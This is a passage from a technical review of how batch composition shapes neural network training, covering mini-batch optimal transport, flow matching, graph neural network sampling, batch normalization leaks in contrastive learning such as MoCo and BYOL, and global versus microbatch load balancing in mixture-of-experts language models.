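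Errors in the text encoder's similarities have an exponential effect on the targets. At $\tau_s = 0.1$, overestimating a caption similarity by 0.1 multiplies that link's relative weight by 2.7, and an overestimate of 0.3 multiplies it by 20. An encoder can also rank captions correctly but give them all high similarities. If every other caption in a batch of 1,024 had a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor's, the anchor's second copy would get about 0.1% of the weight. This may be why Llama 2 did so badly, though the published experiments do not test this. Even a good encoder cannot correct a caption that leaves out what the image shows, and Sobal and colleagues describe the web captions as quite noisy.

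### Pairing two sets at the lowest total cost

Some training methods need a one-to-one matching between two sets of examples instead of a graph with graded links. Optimal transport chooses the matching that minimizes a total over all matched pairs, usually the sum of their distances or squared distances. With n examples on each side, the solver has to consider n² possible pairs, which is impractical for millions of examples. Mini-batch optimal transport draws a small batch from each side and matches only the examples in those batches.

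When a matching is built within a batch, an example's best partner may be missing. If both sides have n examples and training draws m from each, a given example's partner is in the batch with probability m/n. *Improving Mini-batch Optimal Transport via Partial Transportation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two parallel columns of five points. The best overall matching pairs each point with the one directly across from it. Suppose the columns are one unit apart and the batch has points 1, 2 and 3 from the left column and points 3, 4 and 5 from the right. The table gives the squared distances.

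| | Right 3 | Right 4 | Right 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Left 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Left 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The full matching with the lowest total cost is 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. Its cost is 15, and all three pairs are wrong. The correct pair 3–3 has a cost of 1, but including it would force the other points into higher-cost pairs and raise the total to at least 21. Missing partners can therefore also cause an example to be matched wrongly when its own partner is present.

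Nguyen and colleagues address this problem with partial transport, which matches only a chosen fraction of the batch. With a fraction of one third, the solver returns only the lowest-cost pair, 3–3, which is correct. With two thirds, it returns 2–3 and 3–4, at a total cost of 4, and both pairs are wrong. The method therefore depends on choosing a fraction that fits the number of true partners in the batch.

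Partial transport was tested on domain adaptation, in which a classifier trained on labeled images of one kind, such as drawings, has to work on unlabeled images of another kind, such as photographs. Matching within each batch determines which drawings and photographs the model treats as alike, so a wrong pair can attach the wrong label to a photograph. Partial transport raised average accuracy by at least 5.28 points over ordinary mini-batch matching. It was only slightly more accurate than the earlier unbalanced transport method, which penalizes unmatched examples instead of fixing their number. The main advantage of partial transport over that method is that its setting does not need retuning when all the distances change by the same factor.

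### Batch matching in flow models

Flow matching trains a model to turn random noise into data, such as images, by following a path in small steps. For a noise sample $x_0$ and an image $x_1$, training picks a random time t between 0 and 1 and gives the network a point on the straight line between them. The network learns to predict the velocity along that line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad \text{target} = x_1 - x_0$$

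When noise and data samples are paired at random, many of the lines between them cross, so the same point can have very different targets. The network learns the average of these targets, which makes its paths curve, and generating a sample then takes more steps. Many flow models therefore use mini-batch optimal transport to match noise with data before computing the targets. *FLOWR* (2025), which designs drug-like molecules, is one example.

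Matching images to noise within a batch makes each image's target depend on the rest of the batch. Take a one-dimensional "image" at 0.5 and two noise samples, at −1 and 1. If the other image in the batch is at 2, the optimal matching pairs 0.5 with −1, and the target velocity is 1.5. If the other image is at −2, the optimal matching pairs 0.5 with 1, and the target velocity is −0.5. The target changes sign even though the image and the noise samples stay the same.

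*Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) describes batch matching as biased because it generally differs from the best matching of all noise with all data. But this bias doesn't change what an ideal model would generate, because each noise sample and image in the batch still appears exactly once, so the overall distributions of noise and images stay the same.

*The Curse of Conditions* (Cheng and Schwing, 2025) shows that this no longer holds when the user can choose what to generate. In its one-dimensional example, the noise is centered on 0, images of class 0 lie around −2 and images of class 1 lie around 2. Matching assigns nearly all negative noise to class 0 and nearly all positive noise to class 1. At generation time, the noise does not depend on the requested class, so about half the time the model receives a combination it almost never saw in training. In a two-dimensional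 test, batch matching beat random pairing when the model was not given a class but did worse when it was.

C²OT adds a second cost for matching across different conditions. For class labels, this cost is infinite. In effect, each image starts with a random noise sample, and the solver can swap samples only between images of the same class, so every class receives noise from the full distribution. For text prompts, which are rarely identical, the added cost is a weight w times the cosine distance between the prompts' embeddings. Setting w = 0 gives ordinary batch matching, and a very large w rules out almost all swaps. The method adjusts w for each batch so that a chosen share of the possible pairings remains competitive.

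Restricting the swaps leaves fewer candidates for each image. In a batch of 128 images from 1,000 equally common classes, an image shares its class with an average of 0.13 others, so most images keep their random noise. Cheng and Schwing therefore match within a larger batch and train on smaller parts of it. They report that C²OT did better overall than random pairing and ordinary batch matching on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at two resolutions.

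### Very large matching batches

Chen and Levine (2026), in *Scaling Online Optimal Transport Minibatches for Flow Matching*, also separate the two batch sizes, which lets them enlarge the matching without changing the number of examples per update. They prove a bound on how much the velocity targets at a given point and time still vary, on average, when the matching batch has size k:

$$\text{average variance of the target} \;\le\; C_k - C_*$$

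Here $C_k$ is the average squared distance between matched pairs, and $C_*$ is the lowest possible average for the full distributions. The difference shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. Less variation in the targets also reduces gradient noise.

An approximate solver makes large batches computationally practical. It gives each noise sample a probability of being paired with each image in the batch, then draws the sample's partner from those probabilities. The table gives FID, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

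| Matching batch | CIFAR-100, 25 steps | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | ImageNet, 25 steps | ImageNet, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (ordinary matching) | 12.85 | 9.20 | 16.95 | 13.98 |
| 2,048 | 12.77 | 8.77 | | |
| 4,096 | 12.05 | 8.59 | | |
| 6,144 | | | 16.82 | 13.80 |
| 8,192 | 11.85 | 8.44 | 16.44 | 13.73 |
| 10,240 | | | 16.36 | 13.59 |

The first row uses a different solver, so only comparisons among the larger batches isolate the effect of batch size. Among those, every increase lowered FID, but the gains were modest. An 80-fold larger batch, together with the change of solver, improved ImageNet's 25-step score by only 3.5%. The image scores also have no error bars.

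The evidence is firmer for predicting how a signaling protein changes gene activity in blood cells, a task Chen and Levine ran with five random seeds. Enlarging the matching batch from 1,024 to 8,192 reduced the distance between predicted and real cells from 2.531 to 2.432, with standard deviations below 0.02, and cut gradient variance by 45%. On ImageNet, matching 10,240 examples took less than 10% of the time per update and added only about 1 gigabyte of memory to the 40 already in use.

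Matching the whole dataset before training makes the pairing independent of the batch. In *Dual-guided Hierarchical Edge Localization for Large-scale Optimal Transport Across Dimensions*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) matched 1.28 million noise samples with as many ImageNet images in about 42 minutes on one GPU. Their solver stores only a short list of promising pairs, which it updates until the remaining error is negligible.

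They also tested global matching in a flow model that translates one set of face images into another. Over five seeds, the distance between translated and real faces was 6.74 with random pairs (standard deviation 0.68), 6.20 with mini-batch matching (0.42) and 5.74 with global matching (0.15). Mini-batch matching achieved about half the improvement of global matching, though this fraction is a rough estimate because the runs varied considerably.

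### Graph neural networks that lose neighbors

In a graph neural network, the links between nodes exist before training. For example, the nodes might be research papers and the links citations. To classify a paper, the network combines the paper's features with those of its neighbors, their neighbors, and so on. A batch that contains only part of the graph leaves out some of this information, so a node's prediction, and therefore its loss, depends on which other nodes are in the batch.

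Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, study the simplest way of forming batches. At the start of each epoch, they divide the nodes at random into m equal parts and train on one part at a time, keeping only the links within it. A node keeps about 1/m of its neighbors in one epoch and a different selection in the next. They test on the whole graph.

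The table compares this method with training on the whole graph, using the value of m that worked best for each dataset. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals over five seeds.

| Graph | Average neighbors | Best m | Neighbors kept | Accuracy, whole graph | Accuracy, random parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations between papers | 13.8 | 2 | 6.9 | 72.28 ± 0.38 | 72.51 ± 0.19 |
| Products bought together | 50.2 | 10 | 5.0 | 80.42 ± 0.50 | 83.11 ± 0.17 |
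| Social network | 27.3 | 2 | 13.7 | 83.40 ± 0.23 | 83.98 ± 0.08 |

Accuracy depended strongly on the number of batches per epoch, m, even after Wang and colleagues tuned the other training settings separately for each value. On the citation graph and the social network, accuracy fell as m rose. On the product graph, accuracy was highest at m = 10, the largest value tested. The number of links that survived does not explain the difference, since it shrank similarly on all three graphs. The longest path within the sampled parts grew with m on the two graphs where accuracy fell and stayed stable on the product graph, but this is only a correlation across three datasets.

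Using more parts per epoch also means more weight updates. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues trained on random parts of the product graph but summed the gradients and updated the weights only once per epoch. They repeated the comparison with three optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into updates.

| Training on the product graph | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
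| Whole graph | 72.04 | 78.89 | 80.08 |
| Random parts, one update per epoch | 70.94 | 76.84 | 83.01 |
| Random parts, one update per part | 77.70 | 82.60 | 83.15 |

With Adam, nearly all of the improvement came from the missing neighbors. With the other two, missing neighbors lowered accuracy, but the more frequent updates raised it by more. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of frequent updates to an implicit penalty on differences between the batches' gradients. But updating once per part also gives many more updates in the same number of epochs, so the SGD runs may have trained further.

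Other samplers try to keep neighbors together. ClusterGCN builds its batches from METIS clusters, as B3 does, but it scored 0.8 to 3.0 points below random parts on all three graphs. Its clusters preserve more links but differ systematically from one another, and their gradients before training varied far more between batches than those of random parts. A batch that preserves each node's surroundings can therefore represent the whole graph poorly.

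On seven other datasets, each tested with two amounts of labeled data, training on random parts of the graph beat training on the whole graph in 9 of 14 comparisons. The largest gain was 9.6 points and the largest loss was 1.1. The method worked less well for SGFormer, a model in which every node uses information from all the other nodes as well as from its neighbors. Its score on the social network fell from 77.2% to 75.4% when it trained on random halves.

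## Leaks between examples through batch normalization

Batch normalization makes a network's prediction for one example depend on the other examples in the batch, even when the loss formula scores each prediction separately. It is a layer inside the network, and standard ResNets use it throughout. For each internal value, such as how strongly a feature appears in an image, the layer computes the mean and standard deviation over the m examples that a device processes together. It then rescales the value:

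$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_{\mathcal{B}}}{\sigma_{\mathcal{B}}}, \qquad \mu_{\mathcal{B}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j, \qquad \sigma_{\mathcal{B}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j-\mu_{\mathcal{B}})^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Batch normalization then applies a learned scale and offset to each example separately. The table shows what happens to three examples when only the third changes.

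| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Normalized | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Raw values, third one changed | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Normalized | −0.84 | −0.56 | 1.40 |

Example 2 has the same raw value in both cases, but the later layers receive −0.56 instead of 0, so its prediction and loss change. The gradient of its loss also reaches the weights through the other two examples, because their raw values affect the mean and standard deviation.

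After training, a model usually has to handle one image at a time, so the software replaces the batch statistics with moving averages collected during training. Using those averages during training too would remove the dependence on the batch, but *Batch Renormalization* (Ioffe, 2017) explains that this makes training diverge. Gradient steps keep enlarging weights or offsets while the normalization cancels the effect, so they grow without lowering the loss.

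### How many examples share the statistics

With only two examples and one value each, the formula turns any two different numbers into −1 and 1. The later layers then receive information about which number was larger, but not by how much. Image networks lose less information because they also average over positions within each image, but the statistics still become noisier as m shrinks. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat a change in m as a change in the loss. When they raised the global batch size, they added devices and kept 32 images on each so that the loss stayed the same. For the same reason, they advise against computing the statistics over all devices.

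Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, instead kept the global batch at 1,024 and varied m from 2 to 1,024. Error on new images was lowest when m was between 32 and 128. They suggest that a moderate amount of noise helps prevent overfitting, while too much makes even the training images hard to fit.

Much of the added error at m = 2 came from switching to averaged statistics after training. One model trained at m = 2 had an error rate of 35.5% with the usual moving averages and 32.0% with more carefully computed averages, compared with 23.5% for a model trained at m = 32. Normalizing the test images in batches cut the error by about another 6.5 points without changing the trained weights.

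### Training batches with two images per class

Ioffe tested what happens when the examples that share statistics follow a pattern. He trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet with 50 devices, each processing a microbatch of 32 images. In the patterned runs, each microbatch held two images from each of 16 randomly chosen classes.

| Training microbatches | Normalization | Test images | Accuracy |
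|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Batch | One at a time | 78.3 |
| Two images per class | Batch | One at a time | 67 |
| Two images per class | Batch | In batches with two per class | 76.5 |
| Two per class, pairs split between two halves | Batch, within each half | One at a time | 77.4 |
| Two images per class | Batch Renormalization | One at a time | 78.5 |

The second model labeled only 72.8% of its own training images correctly. Ioffe concluded that it had learned to label images that come in pairs.

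A simple example shows how the statistics could make this possible. Suppose a feature equals 1 for images that seem to show a parachute and 0 for all others. If k of the m images have the feature, its value for those images after normalization is $\sqrt{(m-k)/k}$. In a microbatch of 32, that is 5.57 when one image has the feature and 3.87 when two do. Since every class appears in pairs, 5.57 suggests a false alarm and 3.87 suggests a real parachute. When the model later processes one image at a time, normalization with moving averages gives the same value in both cases, so the value no longer helps tell them apart.

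Ioffe's test with paired images changed both the source of the statistics and the make-up of the batch. Wu and Johnson separated the two when they repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50. Their model predicted well in test batches with the training pattern but badly in random ones, even though both used batch statistics, so the pattern itself mattered.

In the most informative control, each device still processed 32 images with two per class, but it normalized them in two halves of 16, with the two images of each pair in different halves. Accuracy rose from 67% to 77.4%, so most of the lost accuracy came from paired images sharing normalization statistics, and little came from training on them in the same update.

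Ioffe's own remedy, Batch Renormalization, corrects the normalized value using the moving averages μ and σ:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_{\mathcal{B}}}{\sigma_{\mathcal{B}}}\, r + d, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_{\mathcal{B}}}{\sigma}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_{\mathcal{B}}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The batch statistics cancel, leaving $(x_i-\mu)/\sigma$, the same value the model computes at inference. In the three-number example, if the moving averages match the first batch, example 2 is again normalized to 0 in the second batch. Training treats r and d as constants when computing gradients, so the gradient still passes through the batch statistics, which prevents the blow-up. Ioffe also limits the range of r and d and phases them in.

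The correction removes the other examples' influence on the prediction but not on the gradient, so replacing the rest of the batch would still change an example's gradient even if the weights stayed fixed. With microbatches of four images, the correction raised accuracy from 74.2% to 76.5%, still below the 78.3% that ordinary batch normalization reached with microbatches of 32. *Batchless Normalization* (2022) makes the mean and standard deviation learned parameters, so the network can process each example independently. These parameters lag one batch behind and adapt slowly if their starting values are far off.

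Patterned batches also occur by accident. Mask R-CNN, a system for finding objects in photographs, classifies many regions of each photograph. If each device has one photograph, all the regions that share normalization statistics come from the same scene. When Wu and Johnson added batch normalization to the region classifier, the system's detection score was 30.7 out of 100, compared with 41.1 without it. Either shuffling the regions across devices or computing the statistics over all devices raised the score to 41.7.

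### Finding the positive by its statistics

In contrastive training, shared batch statistics can reveal which example is the positive. MoCo takes its negatives from a queue of embeddings from earlier batches. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained it with 32 images on each of eight devices. Without a safeguard, the network normalizes the anchor and its positive with statistics from the same 32 images, while the negatives in the queue were normalized with statistics from earlier batches. A model that can detect this difference can pick out the positive without learning anything about what the image shows.

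Without the safeguard, the model soon found the positive more than 99.9% of the time, while its features became worse at classifying ImageNet photographs. The same happened when the negatives came from the current batch. In that case, the signature would only narrow the 256 candidates to the 32 on the same device, but that still makes the task much easier.

To guard against this leak, MoCo shuffles the positives across devices at random before the second encoder processes them, then restores their order. An anchor and its positive then get their statistics from different sets of images. On average, about four of the 31 other images on the positive's device also shared the anchor's device, so the signature is weaker but not gone. He et al. found that shuffling was enough to stop the shortcut.

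SimCLR instead computes the mean and variance over all devices. Its negatives come from the current batch, so positives and negatives then share statistics, and the model can't use them to tell the two apart. This would probably not work for MoCo, because the keys in its queue would still have been normalized with the statistics of earlier batches. Computing statistics over all devices also goes against the advice of Goyal and colleagues, because m then grows with the global batch. The SimCLR runs that compared batch sizes therefore varied the noise in the statistics as well as the number of negatives.

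Another option, which Chen and colleagues mention, is to avoid batch statistics altogether. Layer normalization computes the mean and standard deviation over the features of a single example, and group normalization computes them over subsets of those features. When Richemond, Grill and colleagues replaced batch normalization with layer normalization throughout SimCLR, ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 68.0% (*BYOL works even without batch statistics*, 2020).

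### BYOL

The title of that paper refers to a dispute about whether batch normalization can act as a hidden source of negatives. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) introduced BYOL, a method that uses no negatives. BYOL trains one network to predict, from an altered copy of an image, a second network's output for a different altered copy. The second network's weights are a slow moving average of the first's. Minimizing the loss only increases the cosine similarity between prediction and target, which does not rule out collapse. In practice the networks did not collapse, and it was unclear why.

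Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020), a blog post, describes an attempt to reproduce BYOL in which the researchers accidentally left batch normalization out of the small networks that follow the image encoder, and the model learned nothing. In ten-epoch tests on a small image dataset, accuracy was 57.7% with batch normalization in those networks, 28.3% without it and 29.4% with layer normalization. An untrained network scored 28.8%. Without batch normalization, embeddings of different images had an average similarity of 0.9999, a near-total collapse. With it, the average was 0.88 for copies of the same image and 0.27 for different images.

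The researchers concluded that batch normalization compares each image with the average of its batch, which makes the other images implicit negatives. Subtracting the mean does couple the gradients. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to example i's centered value, the gradient with respect to its raw value is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = g_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j$$

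Subtracting the batch mean cancels any part of the gradient that all the examples share, so training cannot lower the loss by shifting them all in the same direction. *Understanding Self-supervised Learning with Dual Deep Networks* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller theoretical account, in which this subtraction and BYOL's prediction step together create an implicit contrastive term.

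Richemond and colleagues, who included developers of BYOL, tested whether the method needs such a term. They trained four versions for 1,000 epochs on ImageNet.

| BYOL version | Batch statistics during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | Yes | 74.3 |
| No normalization | No | 0.1 |
| No normalization, adjusted starting values | No | 65.7 |
| Group normalization and standardized weights | No | 73.9 |

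For the third version, they ran one batch through the network before training, used its statistics to set the starting scales and offsets, and then removed the normalization. This version did not collapse, although no example could affect another's prediction during training. The fourth version also standardized the network's weights, which uses no batch data. After they adjusted settings such as the learning rate, it came within 0.4 points of the original.

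These results show that BYOL does not need batch statistics, either to avoid collapse or to perform well. Richemond and colleagues suggest that batch normalization mainly compensates for badly scaled starting weights, which affect BYOL twice because the network also produces its own targets. Their shorter runs support this. With no normalization anywhere, SimCLR also scored 0.1%, despite its explicit negatives. BYOL with layer normalization throughout scored 0.1% too. A lack of batch statistics can't explain that failure, as it had seemed to, because the successful fourth version doesn't use them either.

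Tian and colleagues' theory may still describe something that happens in networks that use batch normalization. Imbue had also acknowledged that, without batch normalization, the network could still learn something with weight decay or a different optimizer, though much less reliably.

### Fixed batches with a separable loss

Examples in the same batch share an update even when the model has no batch normalization and the loss is separable. In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a lasting trace of these joint updates. They wanted a way to check whether a set of examples had shaped a model, so that they could evaluate unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model.

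A toy experiment used 10,000 data points with ten features each to train a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to sort them into two classes. The points stayed in the same batches of 64 throughout training. As training went on, the outputs for examples from the same batch became more dependent, by the paper's measure, than those for examples from different batches. The final difference had a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-54}$. Since an ordinary classification loss is separable, any real dependence would have to come from the joint updates.

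The measure makes this hard to conclude. It splits a set of n examples into two halves and computes

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(h-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH), \qquad h = n/2$$

K and L are tables of the similarities between outputs within each half, and H subtracts their averages. The result is high when similar outputs occupy the same positions in both halves. But the halves contain different examples with no natural pairing, so Zhang and colleagues shuffle the second half 200 times and compare the resulting values between sets. When averaged over all possible orders, the measure depends only on how spread out the outputs are within each half, so the difference between sets may only reflect more varied outputs among the batch-mates.

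The p-value does not resolve this, because the 200 reshuffles reuse the same outputs and so are not independent observations. It is weak evidence that the difference would recur with other batches or another training run. The growth of the gap during training is better evidence, because it makes a difference that existed from the start a less likely explanation. But training a classifier also spreads its outputs apart, which could magnify a small initial difference.

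The experiment suggests at most that joint updates can leave a trace in a very small network with fixed batches. The network has only about 1,500 weights for 10,000 examples, so most examples have to share weights. The result may therefore not carry over to large models. With reshuffling, two given examples would share a batch of 64 in only about 0.6% of epochs, so any trace would probably be much weaker. A more direct test would train many networks on the same data with different batch assignments, then check whether two examples' outputs are more closely related in the runs where they shared a batch.

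## Load balancing in mixture-of-experts language models

Language models usually normalize each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, which avoids the leaks that batch normalization causes. But many use a mixture-of-experts design, which can make a token's training depend on the rest of the batch in another way. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The router turns these scores into probabilities and sends the token to the k experts with the highest probabilities. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token.

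Left alone, routers tend to overuse a few experts. In a test for *OLMoE* (2024), an open language model, the router in the first layer initially sent every token to the same expert. It later began using a second one, but the rest stayed almost idle. Uneven use also slows training when the experts are on different devices, because the others have to wait for the busiest. The usual remedy is to add a load-balancing loss, with a small weight, to the main loss:

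$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here N is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and $P_i$ is the router's average probability for that expert. Since $f_i$ is computed by counting tokens, it has no gradient, and training can lower the loss only through $P_i$. In a batch of T tokens, the derivative of the loss with respect to one token's probability for expert i is $N f_i / T$. The loss therefore pushes each token away from the experts that the batch uses most, much as MSN's entropy term pushes images away from the most used clusters.

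### Four experts and four microbatches

Suppose a layer has four experts, each token goes to one of them, and the global batch consists of four equal-sized microbatches, one each of code, mathematics, law and fiction. The router sends each domain to its own expert with probability 1. In the code microbatch, $f$ and $P$ are both (1, 0, 0, 0), so the loss is 4 × 1 = 4. The other three microbatches have the same loss. Over the global batch, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is ¼, so the loss is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1.

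| Routing | Average loss per microbatch | Loss over the global batch |
|---|---|---|
| Each domain to its own expert | 4 | 1 |
| Every domain spread evenly over the experts | 1 | 1 |
| All tokens to one expert | 4 | 4 |

The microbatch loss gives specialized experts the same penalty as a collapsed router, while the global loss penalizes only the collapse. For microbatches of equal size, the difference between the two losses is

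$$\text{average microbatch loss} - \text{global loss} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{Cov}(f_i, P_i)$$

where the covariance is taken across microbatches. In the example it is 3/16 for each expert, which adds 4 × 4 × 3/16 = 3 to the loss. The extra term grows when different microbatches rely on different experts, and averaging over more microbatches does not remove it.

### Balancing over more sequences

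Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open training software computed the loss separately for each microbatch. In large language models, a microbatch often holds only a few sequences, usually packed from a single domain, so the example is more realistic than it looks.

To fix this, they share the selection counts between devices before computing the loss. Each device then multiplies the global $f_i$ by its own $P_i$, and the average over devices equals the global loss exactly. The devices need to send only one number per expert in each layer. Once the global $f_i$ are known, the loss is a sum of one term per token, much like the correlation loss that Yan and colleagues made separable with running estimates.

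When there are too few devices and training must sum gradients over several steps before each update, Qiu and colleagues add up the selection counts in a buffer, compute $f_i$ from the running total, and reset the buffer after the update. The early steps in each cycle therefore balance over fewer sequences than the later ones.

The trained models have 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters, of which 0.6, 2.54 and 6.6 billion, respectively, are active for each token. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts new text, so lower is better.

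| Parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 41.63 | 13.57 | 8.167 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 32 | 42.08 | 15.01 | 8.062 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 512 | 43.48 | 15.31 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 48.97 | 21.30 | 7.347 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 128 | 49.02 | 28.81 | 7.214 |
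| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 128, with buffer | 49.59 | 24.94 | 7.199 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 49.84 | 25.40 | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 59.99 | 48.07 | 5.778 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 60.78 | 54.28 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 54.98 | 42.08 | 5.862 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 128, with buffer | 57.30 | 46.32 | 5.779 |

Perplexity fell every time balancing covered more sequences, and the buffer closed nearly all of the gap between 128 and 512. In the shorter runs of the smallest model, going from 4 sequences to 32 gave about four-fifths of the total improvement. The drop in GSM8K scores from 28.81 to 25.40 between 128 and 512 sequences suggests that these scores are less reliable.

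Reducing the weight of the microbatch balancing loss improved perplexity much less than global balancing did. Qiu and colleagues lowered the weight from 0.008 to 0.004 and 0.001, which reduced perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154 and 8.159, respectively, compared with 8.038 for global balancing.

### The shuffle control

Global balancing estimates $f_i$ from more tokens and from more kinds of text. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) attributes the benefit to the larger number of tokens, on the grounds that small local batches give noisy estimates of the load.

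Qiu and colleagues had already tested this by collecting the routing choices from all devices and computing $f_i$ from a random sample of them. The sample had only as many tokens as one microbatch but came from the whole global batch.

| Source of the selection frequencies | Perplexity, 120 billion tokens | MMLU, 120 billion tokens | Perplexity, 400 billion tokens | MMLU, 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
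| One microbatch | 8.167 | 41.63 | 7.383 | 48.77 |
| Random sample of the same size | 8.041 | 43.37 | 7.214 | 49.68 |
| Global batch | 8.038 | 43.48 | 7.198 | 49.84 |

The random sample recovered 98% of the perplexity gain in the shorter run and 91% in the longer one, so diversity accounts for nearly all of the benefit. A rough calculation shows why the token count mattered so little. A microbatch of four sequences holds 16,384 tokens, and with 4 of 64 experts chosen per token, each expert gets about 1,024 of them. If the tokens are drawn independently, that number varies randomly by only about 3%. The control is therefore weak evidence about training with far smaller microbatches, where noise could matter more.

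### Specialization and speed

With microbatch balancing, no expert processed more than 15% of the tokens in any of the three domains that Qiu and colleagues plotted. With global balancing, many experts processed more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. The router sent several kinds of Chinese text to similar sets of experts, which hardly overlapped with those it chose for code. These differences in how often the router chose an expert do not by themselves show that the expert learned a distinct skill.

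Global balancing slowed the 43-billion-parameter model by 5.8%, from 1.55 to 1.64 seconds per update. Communication accounted for about 1 percentage point, and most of the rest came from devices waiting for those whose experts had more tokens to process. Adding back a microbatch loss with 1% of the global loss's weight cut the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (*MoE Routing Testbed*, 2026) tested the effect separately at Amazon. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, using 32 experts and sending each token to four of them, so that every language could have four experts of its own. They compared 98 configurations that varied the balancing method, its strength, and the number of sequences over which load was balanced. The number of sequences mattered more than the method. Balancing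 over more sequences let experts specialize by language without leaving other experts idle.

The result also held for models with 9.6 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary data. Balancing over 64 sequences gave a lower loss on held-out text than balancing over 16 or 4, although the load was spread about evenly across the experts in all three cases. The largest gains were on specialized text, such as mathematics.

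Falke and colleagues found an exception in the same experiments when they limited how many tokens an expert could process at once and skipped the excess, as some systems do. Under these limits, strong balancing over few sequences gave the lowest loss because it kept experts from exceeding their local limits. The harm from skipping tokens outweighed the benefit of specialization. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem by processing every token, however uneven the load.

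### Balancing with biases

Another method replaces the loss with a bias $b_i$ for each expert. The router picks the experts with the highest sum of score and bias, but uses the score alone to weight their outputs. After each update, in the notation of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), the bias changes by a fixed step u:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{N} - \ell_i\right)$$

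Here $\ell_i$ is the expert's share of all routing choices in the batch. An overused expert becomes less likely to be chosen in the next batch, and an underused one becomes more likely. No gradient passes through the biases, so if the weights and biases are held fixed, replacing the other tokens in the batch doesn't change a token's gradient. The batch's expert loads affect training only through the next batch's routing.

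This delayed effect still depends on which tokens the method counts. When Qiu and colleagues updated the biases from 4 sequences, perplexity was 8.521, and when they used 512, it was 8.080. The number of sequences made less than a third as much difference with the balancing loss. DeepSeek-V3, which popularized the method, counts the load over the whole batch, according to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026).

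A newer variant computes each bias directly from a quantile of the routing scores. Counts from different devices can be added, but the average of their quantiles generally differs from the quantile of the combined data. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that biases computed from averaged quantiles depend on how the batch is divided among devices.

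### Adoption, and trouble with very sparse models

According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 uses the global loss, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use biases. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the biases and adds a slight balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within each sequence. DeepSeek-V3 has a similar term, so *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against calling that model free of balancing losses. DeepSeek-V4's first few mixture-of-experts layers instead choose experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity, so their routing cannot depend on the batch.

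The language models in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) that use a balancing loss still compute it locally, from each device's own data.

Global balancing was close to a requirement for the model in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), which restricts each document to a limited pool of experts so that users can later keep only the experts they need. Microbatch balancing pushed each document's tokens toward many experts, which conflicted with this restriction and made training unstable. Training was stable with global balancing. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered the finished model's scores on subject-specific tests by about 1 point, compared with 10 points for a standard model. The standard model apparently also used global balancing, which suggests that global balancing allows specialization but does not by itself produce experts that work well without the rest.

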